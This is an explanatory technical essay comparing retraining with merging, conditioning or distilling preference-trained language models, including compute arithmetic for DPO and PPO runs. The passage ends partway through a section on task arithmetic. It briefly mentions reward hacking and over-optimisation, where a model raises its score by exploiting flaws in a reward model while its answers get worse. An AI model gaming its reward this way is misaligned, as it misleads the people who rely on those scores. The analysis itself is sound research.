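# Combining fine-tuned language models after preference training, or training again: compute costs and when the substitution is sound

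## What is being compared

Preference training moves a language model toward responses people rate highly. Each run aims at one target, but most developers have several. They may want an assistant that answers questions fully and also declines dangerous ones, or a model that suits groups of users with different tastes. They can train again on the desired mix of targets, or combine models that earlier runs adapted to the separate targets. Some released models were made by combining others. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mentions that Cohere merged the weights of specialised models to make Command A and that Xiaomi distilled several specialised teachers into MiMo-V2-Flash.

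Take a simple case. A developer has one helpful model and one harmless model, both tuned from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's parameters), and wants a model that is 70% the one and 30% the other. Four routes are open:

- Retraining. The developer returns to the shared checkpoint and runs preference training once more, on a reward made of 0.7 times the helpfulness score plus 0.3 times the harmlessness score.
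- Weight merging. The developer multiplies every parameter of the helpful model by 0.7 and every parameter of the harmless model by 0.3, then adds them up.
- Decoding-time combination. Both models stay as they are and run side by side, and a rule mixes their probabilities for each next word.
- Distillation. A new student model learns to reproduce the predictions of the two existing models.

Retraining starts from the checkpoint, so it does not repeat pre-training. It is the only method that optimises the 70/30 mix directly, so it is the standard for judging the others.

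### From raw text to a specialist

In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of unlabelled text. Tie (2025), in *Large Language Models Post-training*, groups everything that follows under post-training, the methods that fit the general model to particular tasks or to users' requirements. Supervised fine-tuning, normally the first of these methods, continues next-token training on prompts paired with good answers. This teaches the model to answer a question, where a pre-trained model might just continue the text.

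Preference training usually starts from the fine-tuned model as a shared checkpoint, which researchers then call the reference policy. In this literature, a policy is a language model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A specialist is a policy made by adapting the shared checkpoint to one target through preference training.

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for the preference stage. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Labelers then ranked responses to 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The team then trained the fine-tuned model on 31,000 prompts to raise that number. Labelers preferred the output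 of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

A reward model needs an assumption that links its rewards to human choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between the two responses' rewards. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-reward response has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if the gap is 2.

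The last step used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes the better-scoring ones more likely while keeping each update small. This takes a lot of compute and can be unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removed both the separate reward model and the sampling. Its method, DPO, trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and makes larger updates for pairs that the policy currently puts in the wrong order. Lambert reports that several comparisons place DPO slightly behind reinforcement learning in quality, though many developers keep using it because it is much simpler.

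### The objective that PPO and DPO share

Both methods pursue the same goal, a high expected reward without straying too far from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

Here x is a prompt, y a response, r the reward, π the policy in training and π_ref the reference policy. The KL divergence measures how far the two policies differ. It is the average, over responses sampled from π, of the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability to π_ref's. The coefficient β sets how strongly that difference is penalized, so a large β keeps the policy close to its starting point. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and because the policy may otherwise collapse onto a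 few high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy's probability for each response is the reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, and divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Flipping the sign of the objective and dividing by β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Adding and subtracting log Z(x) shows that this average equals the KL divergence between π and the distribution in the formula, minus log Z(x). Since log Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, that distribution is the optimum.

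Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes it far too expensive to compute for a language model. DPO gets around it. Solving the formula for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x), and since Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two rewards on the same prompt, the Z terms cancel. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except probabilities, with y_w for the preferred response, y_l for the rejected one and σ for the logistic function:

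$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

The exact solution is the best of all possible distributions. A real run trains a finite network for a limited number of steps on limited data, so at best it gets close to that optimum. Some arguments for combining models start from the formula for the exact solution, and they are only as reliable as the specialists' fit to that formula.

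### Objectives, weightings and the Pareto front

For the 70/30 model, the reward in the formula is 0.7 times the helpfulness reward plus 0.3 times the harmlessness reward. Each reward is an objective, and the pair (0.7, 0.3) is a weighting, meaning numbers that sum to one and set how much each objective counts. Two objectives can be weighted in any number of ways, and different users may want different weightings.

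The weighting matters because the objectives conflict. Anthropic's researchers collected separate comparison data for helpfulness and harmlessness, and their paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), notes that the two often oppose each other. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A response that answers in full ranks higher on helpfulness, while one that refuses and mentions the legal risks ranks higher on harmlessness.

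An example with invented numbers shows how the weighting affects responses to such a prompt. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give a full, dangerous answer or a refusal, and the full answer scores 2 points higher on helpfulness while the refusal scores 4 points higher on harmlessness. With a 70/30 weighting of helpfulness and harmlessness, the full answer leads by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.2. If β is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the full answer by exp(0.2/0.1), about 7.4, and gives that answer 88% of the time. At 60/40, the refusal leads by 0.4 and the full answer's share drops to 2%. If β is 1, the same change in weighting reduces its share only from 55% to 40%. A 70% weight on helpfulness therefore does not mean that 70% of responses will be the more helpful one, and the weight has little meaning unless the two rewards use comparable scales.

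Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, describe this kind of sensitivity as a weakness of retraining, because small changes in preference can require quite different policies and the developer then needs a fine grid of weightings with a model for each. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, note that retraining needs one model per weighting, while weight merging and decoding-time combination need one per objective. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) extends DPO to several objectives, which avoids reinforcement learning and reduces the compute each run needs, but every new weighting still requires a new run.

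Across all weightings, the useful policies are those that cannot gain on one objective without losing on another, and together they form the Pareto front. On a chart of helpfulness against harmlessness, the front is the outer edge of what is achievable, and a combined model that falls inside it could be better on both. Nobody knows the true front for a real language model, because better data or a better algorithm could push it outward. Rame and colleagues therefore define the front relative to a training procedure and compare merged with retrained models while holding everything else constant.

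A reward model can also measure less than the name of its objective suggests. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) tested reward models trained on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. The helpfulness-trained models did best on standard helpfulness tests, but the harmlessness-trained models did better on adversarial ones, which penalise misleading answers that look helpful. A policy tuned for "helpfulness" has learned whatever its reward model scores, and a combined model may gain or lose on qualities that neither label mentions.

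### Preference rewards and verifiable rewards

In all of these examples, a learned model of human judgement supplies the reward. A verifiable reward comes from a check, such as a unit test that runs the code or a script that compares the final answer with the known one. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training that keeps the objective above but replaces the reward model with a verification function. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the same formula, including the KL penalty, with a reward of either 0 or 1.

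*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) says such checks eliminate subjective bias and reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the scorer. This is probably an overstatement, because a check on the final answer leaves the rest of the response unscored. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that models trained this way can abstain less often when they do not know the answer, judge their own certainty less accurately and follow instructions less closely.

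When comparing combining with retraining, the bigger difference is whether the objectives apply to the same prompts. Helpfulness and harmlessness are both scored on the same response, so on some prompts no policy can satisfy both. Specialists trained with verifiable rewards usually cover different subjects, such as mathematics and coding. Their prompts differ, so one policy can in principle do well on all of them, and any conflict comes from sharing the network's parameters. *To Mix or To Merge* trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use, and found little interference and some mutual benefit among the reasoning subjects.

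Joint training, one run on all domains together, does not always avoid conflicts between domains. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) found that it consistently made a corporate model worse at following instructions, because the model optimized for the other rewards and followed strict constraints less closely.

Much of the evidence from 2026 comes from models trained with verifiable rewards, whereas studies such as *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) deal with helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A developer can infer little from a successful merge of mathematics and coding specialists about how merging would affect the trade-off between helping and refusing.

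### Three situations

Whether combining models saves compute depends on what the developer has at the start. If the specialist models already exist, perhaps because other teams built them for their own products or published them, the compute used to train them is spent whichever route the developer takes, so the comparison is only between the compute needed to combine them and the compute needed to retrain.

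If the specialists do not exist yet, the compute needed to train them counts towards the total for combining, and joint training can then take less compute. In *To Mix or To Merge*, joint training on five domains took 58.3% of the GPU-hours (one graphics processor in use for one hour) needed to train five specialists and distil them into one model. For a developer who already had the five specialists, distillation alone would have taken about a seventh as many GPU-hours as joint training.

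Sometimes the training data cannot be pooled. Two hospitals, for example, might each tune a model on patient conversations that neither may share. Joint training on those conversations is then impossible, and the practical choice is between a combined model and a single specialist. However, retraining with PPO requires prompts and reward models but not the original comparisons, so it remains possible if a hospital is free to share its reward model.

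Inconvenience is a weaker obstacle to joint training. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) calls joint reinforcement learning across tasks impractical in real applications because the environments and reward models for every task must run in parallel. That is a real engineering burden, but *To Mix or To Merge* reports such a run across five domains, including tool use.

### When a combined model is a sound substitute

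A combined model is a sound substitute for a retrained one if it matches the retrained model on the target objectives, within measurement error, without losing other behaviour. The comparison is fair only if both models start from the same checkpoint, use comparable data and are tuned with similar care.

Equal reward scores are not enough to show that two models meet the objectives equally well, because a policy can raise a learned reward while its answers get worse (over-optimisation). Shi and colleagues concede for this reason that higher rewards alone do not justify a method. The comparison must also include distance from the reference policy or a reading of actual responses.

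Measurement error is larger than many comparisons allow for. Lambert reports that the Olmo 3 project ran the same evaluations three times on each of 14 models. A model's score varied with a standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 0.22 points on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. If the noise is roughly normal, two equally good models would differ by two points or more on GPQA about a third of the time. Averaging scores over repeated tests reduces this noise. Training adds more noise because a run's random seed can noticeably change the finished model, and measuring that effect requires repeating the training.

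A finding of "no significant difference" should therefore be reported with its margin. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that merged specialists were statistically indistinguishable from a jointly trained model on the main metric of AppWorld, a benchmark for software agents, and that leads of one or two tasks are within the noise in that set-up. The result rules out a large loss from merging but not a small one.

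The requirement about other behaviour goes back to the first large preference-training project. Ouyang and colleagues found that their model became unintentionally worse at reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They called this loss an "alignment tax" and recovered most of it by mixing pre-training text into the updates. Combining specialists can carry similar losses into the merged model. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, long training on a single domain lowered scores on general benchmarks so much that none of the specialists could serve as the production model. Tests for such losses have to cover the retrained model as well, because a two-point drop on translation is no reason to avoid merging if retraining causes the same drop.

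## What it costs to train for several preferences

The compute saved by combining models depends on how much the training run it replaces would have used. For a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token, a short calculation gives that amount in FLOP (single additions or multiplications).

### The arithmetic of one run

For a model with N parameters, the forward pass, which predicts the next token, takes about 2N FLOP per token because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which consists of two calculations, each as large as the forward pass. One carries the error back from layer to layer, and the other finds the gradient for each parameter, which determines how that parameter should change. The backward pass therefore adds about 4N FLOP per token, bringing the total to about 6N.

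This count leaves out the computation for comparing tokens with one another in the attention layers, which grows with the length of the text. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, this computation adds about 1% to the count at 500 tokens and about 15% at 9,000.

DPO computes the probability of every token in both responses of a pair, under both the policy being trained and the reference policy. PPO must also generate and score each response, and it usually trains a critic, a second network that estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses no critic. It samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average.

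| Work per response token | DPO | PPO with critic | Without critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate the token | – | 2N | 2N |
| Reference policy's probability | 2N | 2N | 2N |
| Reward model | – | 2N | 2N |
| Critic's estimate | – | 2N | – |
| Update the policy | 6N | 6N | 6N |
| Update the critic | – | 6N | – |
| Total | 8N | 20N | 12N |

With two sequences per pair, L tokens per sequence (prompt included) and D pairs, one DPO epoch, a single pass through the data, costs

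$$C_{\mathrm{DPO}} \approx 2L \times 8N \times D = 16\,N L D$$

The reference policy never changes, so a developer can store its probabilities, and each later epoch then costs only 12NLD.

The PPO figures rest on more assumptions: all four networks have N parameters, each response is used for one update, and the prompt is short. A prompt as long as the response roughly doubles the total. If the developer makes k passes over each batch of responses, the compute with a critic is 8N + 12Nk per token, or 56N for four passes. Smaller reward models reduce the total, and replacing the reward model with a unit test lowers the critic-free total to about 10N.

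### An 8-billion-parameter example

With N = 8 billion, L = 500 and D = 60,000, one DPO epoch takes 16 × 8×10⁹ × 500 × 60,000 = 3.84×10¹⁸ FLOP. An Nvidia H100 GPU peaks at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the run takes about 2.7 GPU-hours, so eight GPUs would finish it in 20 minutes. PPO with a critic on the same 60 million tokens takes 9.6×10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 6.7 GPU-hours at the same utilisation.

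Low-rank adapters save less compute than their small number of trained parameters might suggest. They freeze the original weights and train a pair of small matrices beside each large one. Szep, Rueckert and colleagues (2024) report in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* that such methods update less than 1% of parameters. The frozen weights need no gradients, which saves 2N per token, but the error must still be backpropagated through them. Training therefore takes about 4N per token instead of 6N. The DPO example falls to 12NLD, or 2.0 GPU-hours, and PPO falls from 20N to 16N if both the policy and the critic use adapters. The larger saving is in memory. Quality need not suffer at this scale, since Szep and colleagues report that parameter-efficient methods often match or beat full fine-tuning below 100,000 samples.

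### Why real runs take longer

Reported training runs can use far more compute than the DPO example. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) gives OpenAI's compute figures for its largest InstructGPT models in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64×10¹⁹ FLOP. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9, PPO with added pre-training updates took 60, and pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640. The PPO stage used less than 2% as much compute as pre-training, but its 5.2×10²¹ FLOP is more than a thousand times the total for the DPO example. The model was 22 times as large, which explains only part of the difference.

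Training reasoning models takes more compute because their answers are longer. Türkoğlu notes that DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8,793 thinking tokens per problem on one collection of competition mathematics. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter model wrote eight answers of that length to each of 60,000 prompts, with a script checking the results and no critic. The run would take about 3.4×10²⁰ FLOP, excluding attention, or about 88 times as much as the DPO example.

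Such runs also take more time per FLOP than DPO, because generation uses a GPU inefficiently. DPO trains on finished responses, so the GPU can process all their tokens in parallel. Generation produces one token at a time, and each step requires reading every weight from memory. For the 8-billion-parameter model that is 16 gigabytes, which an H100 reads in about 5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token of one response takes less than a fiftieth of a millisecond. Responses generated together can share each read, but it takes about 300 of them to keep the arithmetic units busy.

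Long responses make such batches hard to fit in GPU memory. Attention stores a record of every earlier token, which takes about 0.13 megabytes each in a model built like Llama 3 8B. That comes to about 20 gigabytes for 300 responses of 500 tokens, and about 350 gigabytes for 300 responses of 8,800 tokens, several times the 80 gigabytes on an H100. Responses also differ in length, so some of the hardware may sit idle until the longest one finishes.

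*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports GPU times that allow a rough comparison between generating responses and training on them. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 for 20,000 steps on existing responses took 54.0 GPU-hours. Each later round generated 20,000 new responses, scored them and trained for 4,000 steps, which took 49.6 GPU-hours in total. If the training steps ran at the same speed, training took about 11 of those hours, and generation and scoring took the other 39. Producing and scoring a response therefore took about 7 seconds of GPU time, compared with 1.2 seconds to train on one, although generation needs fewer FLOP. The team used older V100 GPUs and 8-bit weights, and a modern generation engine would narrow the gap.

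### One run per weighting

Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) means retraining the model on a weighted reward, usually with PPO. Each weighting needs its own run, and the number of weightings grows quickly with the number of objectives. If the weights vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 weightings of two objectives, 66 of three and 286 of four. Even at 2.7 GPU-hours per run, as in the DPO example, 286 runs would take about 770 GPU-hours.

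*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* makes each run cheaper with multi-objective DPO (MODPO). Suppose a developer has helpfulness comparisons and a reward model r_s for harmlessness, with weights w_h and w_s. The exact solution for the weighted reward gives

$$w_h r_h + w_s r_s = \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \beta\log Z$$

Solving for r_h and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry model makes Z cancel, as in ordinary DPO, and leaves

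$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w_h}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right] - \frac{w_s}{w_h}\big[r_s(x,y_w) - r_s(x,y_l)\big]\right)\right]$$

The last term is a margin. Suppose the weights are 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and the more helpful response scores 2 points lower on harmlessness. The margin then adds 0.3/0.7 × 2 = 0.86 inside the logistic function, so the loss pushes the policy less strongly toward that response. If the more helpful response is also safer, the margin makes the push stronger. The same harmlessness model can be used for every weighting.

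Training one policy on a safety task took 4.0 GPU-hours with MODPO and 13.8 with MORLHF. On long-form question answering, it took 9.4 GPU-hours with MODPO and 34.0 with MORLHF. MORLHF used about 3.5 times as many GPU-hours in both cases, whereas the formulas give a ratio of 2.5 for equal numbers of tokens. Slow generation probably explains part of the difference, but extra passes over each batch or different token counts could also contribute.

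MODPO used less compute than MORLHF without producing worse policies. On the safety task, with simulated feedback, MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's, somewhat better on helpfulness and slightly worse on harmlessness. At β = 0.1, the two methods also achieved equally good trade-offs between reward and distance from the reference policy. At β = 0.5, MODPO had a larger lead but drifted slightly more. On question answering, MODPO did better throughout. All of these results come from automatic graders, and nearly all involve only two objectives.

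Results on one task may not carry over to others. Yang and colleagues found that MODPO balanced two objectives on an assistant task but not on summaries of Reddit posts.

### One model that takes the weighting as input

A single training run can cover all weightings if the model learns to adjust its responses to them. Yang and colleagues did this without reinforcement learning, using a method called RiC. The developer scores every response in an existing dataset with reward models and adds those scores to the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model which kinds of response go with which scores. When the model is used, the prompt contains the scores the user wants.

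A rule converts the weights into target scores. With two objectives, any objective weighted at least one half gets the highest target, and the other gets a target that rises in proportion to its weight. Scores run from about −4 to +4, so a 70/30 weighting gives targets of +4 for helpfulness and −4 + 2 × 0.3 × 8 = +0.8 for harmlessness. The rule was motivated by a simplified optimisation problem and worked better than a plain linear one. But applying the rule does not maximise 0.7 times one reward plus 0.3 times the other under a KL penalty, so "70/30" means something different for this model than for a retrained one.

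RiC took 153 GPU-hours with two rounds of newly generated responses, while MORLHF took 1,477 to run PPO once for each of five weightings. Merging two PPO policies took 623. If the three extra runs account for the difference between the PPO totals, each run took about 285 GPU-hours, and the remaining 53 presumably went to the supervised stage the runs shared. For a single weighting, MORLHF would then take about 338 GPU-hours to RiC's 153, so RiC's 90% saving depends on wanting five weightings.

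RiC also reached a better front than MORLHF, which consistently beat merging. Part of RiC's advantage on the summary task may come from starting with the base model, which already scored well on faithfulness to the original post. The PPO runs started from a fine-tuned model that had lost some of that faithfulness, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of conditioning on rewards.

Other methods build the reward weights into the network. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), Conditional Language Policy (CLP) feeds the weights into the attention layers, and Panacea places them inside the adapters. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues report in *Conditional Language Policy* (2024) that their conditioned models outperformed and Pareto-dominated existing multi-objective methods on two summarisation datasets.

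However, a conditioned model may respond only weakly to the weighting it is given. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) measured how far average scores moved as the weighting went from all harmlessness to all helpfulness. On the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the scores of a version of CLP that states the weighting in the prompt moved by 0.30 points for helpfulness and 0.38 for harmlessness. Three times, giving helpfulness more weight lowered the helpfulness score. The experiment did not include CLP's attention-layer version, but the paper's version of Panacea, which puts the weighting into the parameters, had an even narrower range on this model, so that approach does not guarantee control either.

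LambdaMix trains one adapter per objective in a single run. Each weighting sets both the mixture of adapters that generates the responses and the weights on the rewards for those responses. Changing the weighting then moved scores by 1.93 and 1.98 points. When only the mixture or only the reward weights varied during training, scores moved by less than 0.2 points. This is probably because fixing the reward weights trains every mixture toward the same balance, while fixing the mixture means only one is trained.

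LambdaMix needed one run of 32,000 generated responses, while five policies for five fixed weightings needed 160,000. At equal weights, it scored higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness than all ten policies trained for a fixed weighting with two GRPO variants. The best of the ten at the same weighting scored 5.04 on helpfulness and 7.75 on harmlessness, compared with 5.59 and 8.49 for LambdaMix. A retrained policy is therefore not an upper limit on performance, and matching a weak one is little evidence that a merged model is good.

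Learned reward models from the Safe RLHF project graded these responses, and models from the same project supplied the training rewards, so over-optimisation could have inflated the scores. On a fourth model, Olmo 3 7B, a method that trains separate experts and routes between them covered a larger area of trade-offs than conditioning did. All three tasks had only two objectives. Conditioning also requires the developer to have every reward ready when training starts, so adding an objective requires a new run.

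Letting users adjust the reward setting also raises a safety problem. Yang and colleagues warn that a malicious user could ask for a harmful setting, and Karouzos and Aletras advise testing the available settings and restricting them where needed. With separate models, the developer can choose not to release the dangerous ones.

### Continued training of an existing policy

A developer who already has a 50/50 policy might train it a little further to reach 70/30. This still takes one run per weighting, but each run is shorter, so both compute formulas apply with fewer pairs or tokens. The experiments above start the run for each weighting from a common model, so they do not measure how much shorter the runs could be. The nearest evidence comes from RiC's extra rounds, which continue from the same model. They improved its front and took about 50 GPU-hours each.

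The reference policy can easily go wrong here. Many training scripts take the starting model as the reference by default. The 50/50 policy is proportional to π_ref exp(r_old/β), so if it becomes the new reference, the optimum of the second run is

$$\pi \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{old}}\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{new}}}{\beta}\right) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{old}}+r_{\mathrm{new}}}{\beta}\right)$$

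The two rewards add up, so training on 0.5/0.5 and then 0.7/0.3 gives a total of 1.2 times helpfulness plus 0.8 times harmlessness, which produces a 60/40 policy with half the intended penalty. To get a 70/30 policy, the developer can either keep the original checkpoint as the reference or train on the difference between the two rewards, here 0.2 times helpfulness minus 0.2 times harmlessness.

Even with the right reference, a policy that almost always gives the same answer is slow to change. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, the 60/40 policy gave the full answer 2% of the time and the 70/30 policy gave it 88% of the time. If a run toward 70/30 starts from the 60/40 policy and samples eight responses per prompt, about 86% of the groups contain no full answer, so they provide no evidence that the full answer now earns more reward. From the shared checkpoint, where both answers are equally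 likely, fewer than 1% of groups lack a full answer. Continued training therefore suits small changes in weighting, while restarting from the shared checkpoint may be faster for large ones.

### What FLOP leave out

Labels can cost more than computing. At a hypothetical 10 cents per comparison, 60,000 comparisons cost $6,000, while 2.7 GPU-hours at $3 cost about $8. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that human annotation is expensive and carries ethical risks, and that developers increasingly use models as cheaper annotators. They also found that the preferences of off-the-shelf models such as GPT-4o differed significantly from people's, so a model trained on the cheaper labels may learn preferences that differ from people's too. The developer pays for labels once per objective, however many weightings follow, so labels cost about the same for retraining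 as for combining newly trained specialists.

If one run takes 2.7 GPU-hours, trying every combination of five values of β and three learning rates takes about 40. Good settings don't always transfer between models. In tests by Karouzos and Aletras on mathematics problems with formatting instructions, rescaling each reward before adding them up helped two of the four models and hurt the other two. A developer finds out whether rescaling helps by running both versions. Failed runs add to the total. If a quarter of runs diverge and have to start again, the average compute per finished policy rises by a third.

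The hardware a run needs depends on how much memory it uses. Full training with the common Adam optimizer takes about 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and running averages, or 128 gigabytes for 8 billion parameters. DPO adds 16 gigabytes for the frozen reference policy. PPO with four networks of equal size needs about 288 gigabytes, the memory of nearly four H100s, before storing any responses. With adapters, one frozen copy of the model can also serve as the reference, since switching the adapter off restores the original model. Storing the frozen weights in 4 bits saves more memory. Türkoğlu cites a 65-billion-parameter model that researchers fine-tuned this way in under 48 gigabytes, but they did not establish that it matched full 16-bit training at that size.

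Engineering time is harder to estimate. DPO resembles ordinary supervised training, while PPO requires a generation system, a reward service and two networks that are trained together. With every method, testing grows with the number of weightings offered. Five retrained policies require five rounds of safety tests, and a conditioned model must be tested across its whole range, because a model that responds safely at a 50/50 weighting may not do so at 90/10.

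## Averaging the weights of trained policies

Rewarded soups, which Rame and colleagues proposed in 2023, is a form of weight merging. The developer averages the specialists' weights, or parameters, in proportions that suit the user. The name comes from model soups, an earlier technique that averages models trained for the same objective with different settings.

### From specialists to one network

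The recipe for N objectives is short:

1. Train N specialists from the same checkpoint, each on one reward, with all other settings the same.
2. Choose coefficients λ that are not negative and sum to one, and average the specialists' parameters θ with them. Try several choices of λ on validation prompts, score the responses with the user's weighted reward, and keep the best.
3. Use the averaged network like any other model.

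$$\theta(\lambda)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\,\theta_i$$

Averaging two 8-billion-parameter models takes two multiplications and one addition per parameter, or 24 billion operations in total, which is fewer than one of the models needs to generate two tokens. The averaged model is the same size as one specialist and runs at the same speed. Searching over λ requires generating and scoring responses but no training, so the developer can repeat the search whenever a user's preferences change.

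A developer can also skip the search and set λ equal to the weighting, using 0.7 and 0.3 for a 70/30 preference. In an image-captioning test with two rewards, Rame and colleagues found that this shortcut and a search on held-out data both came close to the best available average. But the shortcut has no general justification, and it fails in some very simple cases.

### Two hypotheses

A neural network is not a linear function of its parameters, so the average of two good models could be a bad one. Rame and colleagues rely on two working hypotheses. The first is linear mode connectivity. It requires that for every reward R_k and every choice of λ, the averaged model scores at least as well as the average of the specialists' scores:

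$$R_k\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\;\ge\;\sum_i\lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

Suppose a helpful specialist scores 3 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness, and a harmless specialist has the scores reversed. The model made by averaging their weights equally must then score at least 2 on both. This is a low standard, because a developer who sent each prompt to one of the two specialists at random would also average 2 on both without merging.

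The other hypothesis, Pareto optimality, is much stronger. It holds if the averages include a policy for every point on the Pareto front. If the best average scores 2.3 on both objectives and a retrained policy scores 2.8 on both, Pareto optimality fails even though linear mode connectivity holds.

When Pareto optimality holds, the averages cover the Pareto front, so for any weighting of the objectives, some average is the best policy. For example, the best policy for a 70/30 weighting must be on the front, because any policy that beat it on one objective without losing on the other would have a higher weighted sum. This shows that a suitable λ exists but does not identify it.

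### Why the specialists need a shared starting point

Two networks can compute the same function with very different parameters. Suppose one network detects rudeness with its first neuron and length with its second, while another has the two neurons swapped but gives identical outputs. In their average, both neurons respond to a blend of rudeness and length, and the averaged network may detect neither well. Networks trained separately from random starting points differ in this way across millions of neurons, and linear mode connectivity fails for them. Researchers have tried reordering the neurons to match before averaging, but Rame and colleagues describe the results so far as moderate.

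Fine-tuning from a shared checkpoint mostly avoids the problem because each run moves the parameters only a little, so neurons keep their roles. For parameters that stay close, there is also a mathematical argument. Write f(θ) for the network's output and θ_λ for the average (1−λ)θ₁ + λθ₂. The first specialist differs from the average by λ(θ₁−θ₂), and the second by −(1−λ)(θ₁−θ₂). In a first-order expansion around θ_λ, weighting the two outputs by 1−λ and λ makes these differences cancel, which leaves

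$$(1-\lambda)\,f(\theta_1)+\lambda f(\theta_2)\;=\;f(\theta_\lambda)+O\big(\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2\big)$$

Averaging the parameters of two models gives nearly the same output as running both and averaging their predictions. Halving the distance between the two models' parameters cuts the error in this approximation to about a quarter. In the captioning test, averaging the predictions worked better than averaging the parameters, but it doubles the compute for every response.

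Shi and colleagues showed how much the success of averaging depends on the models' parameters being close. They trained two T5-large models, one for relevance and one for factuality, and the averages performed comparably to a mix of the two models' predictions. They then reversed the signs of the query and key matrices in the last two attention layers of one model. Attention uses only the product of queries and keys, so the sign changes cancel and the model behaves exactly as before, but the averages became noticeably worse. An equal average of a matrix and a near-copy with its sign reversed is close to zero, so merging erased what those layers had learned. Ordinary fine-tuning would not reverse signs this way, so the experiment demonstrates a weakness of the argument more than a practical danger.

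Coefficients outside 0 to 1 also move the parameters too far. Shi and colleagues combined a helpful and a harmless specialist with coefficients of 5 and −4, and the merged model just repeated a single word. The leading error in the approximation above is proportional to λ(1−λ), so it is 80 times as large for these coefficients as for an equal average.

Longer training could also move the specialists' weights further apart. Rame and colleagues doubled the number of training epochs for news summaries and for captions, and the averages still performed well. This suggests that averaging can tolerate somewhat longer runs of the same kind, but the summary runs lasted only two epochs before the doubling.

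### Task arithmetic and TIES

A task vector is a fine-tuned model's parameters minus those of its starting checkpoint, τ = θ − θ₀. Task arithmetic builds a new model by adding scaled task vectors to the checkpoint:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}}=\theta_0+\sum_i\alpha_i\,\tau_i$$

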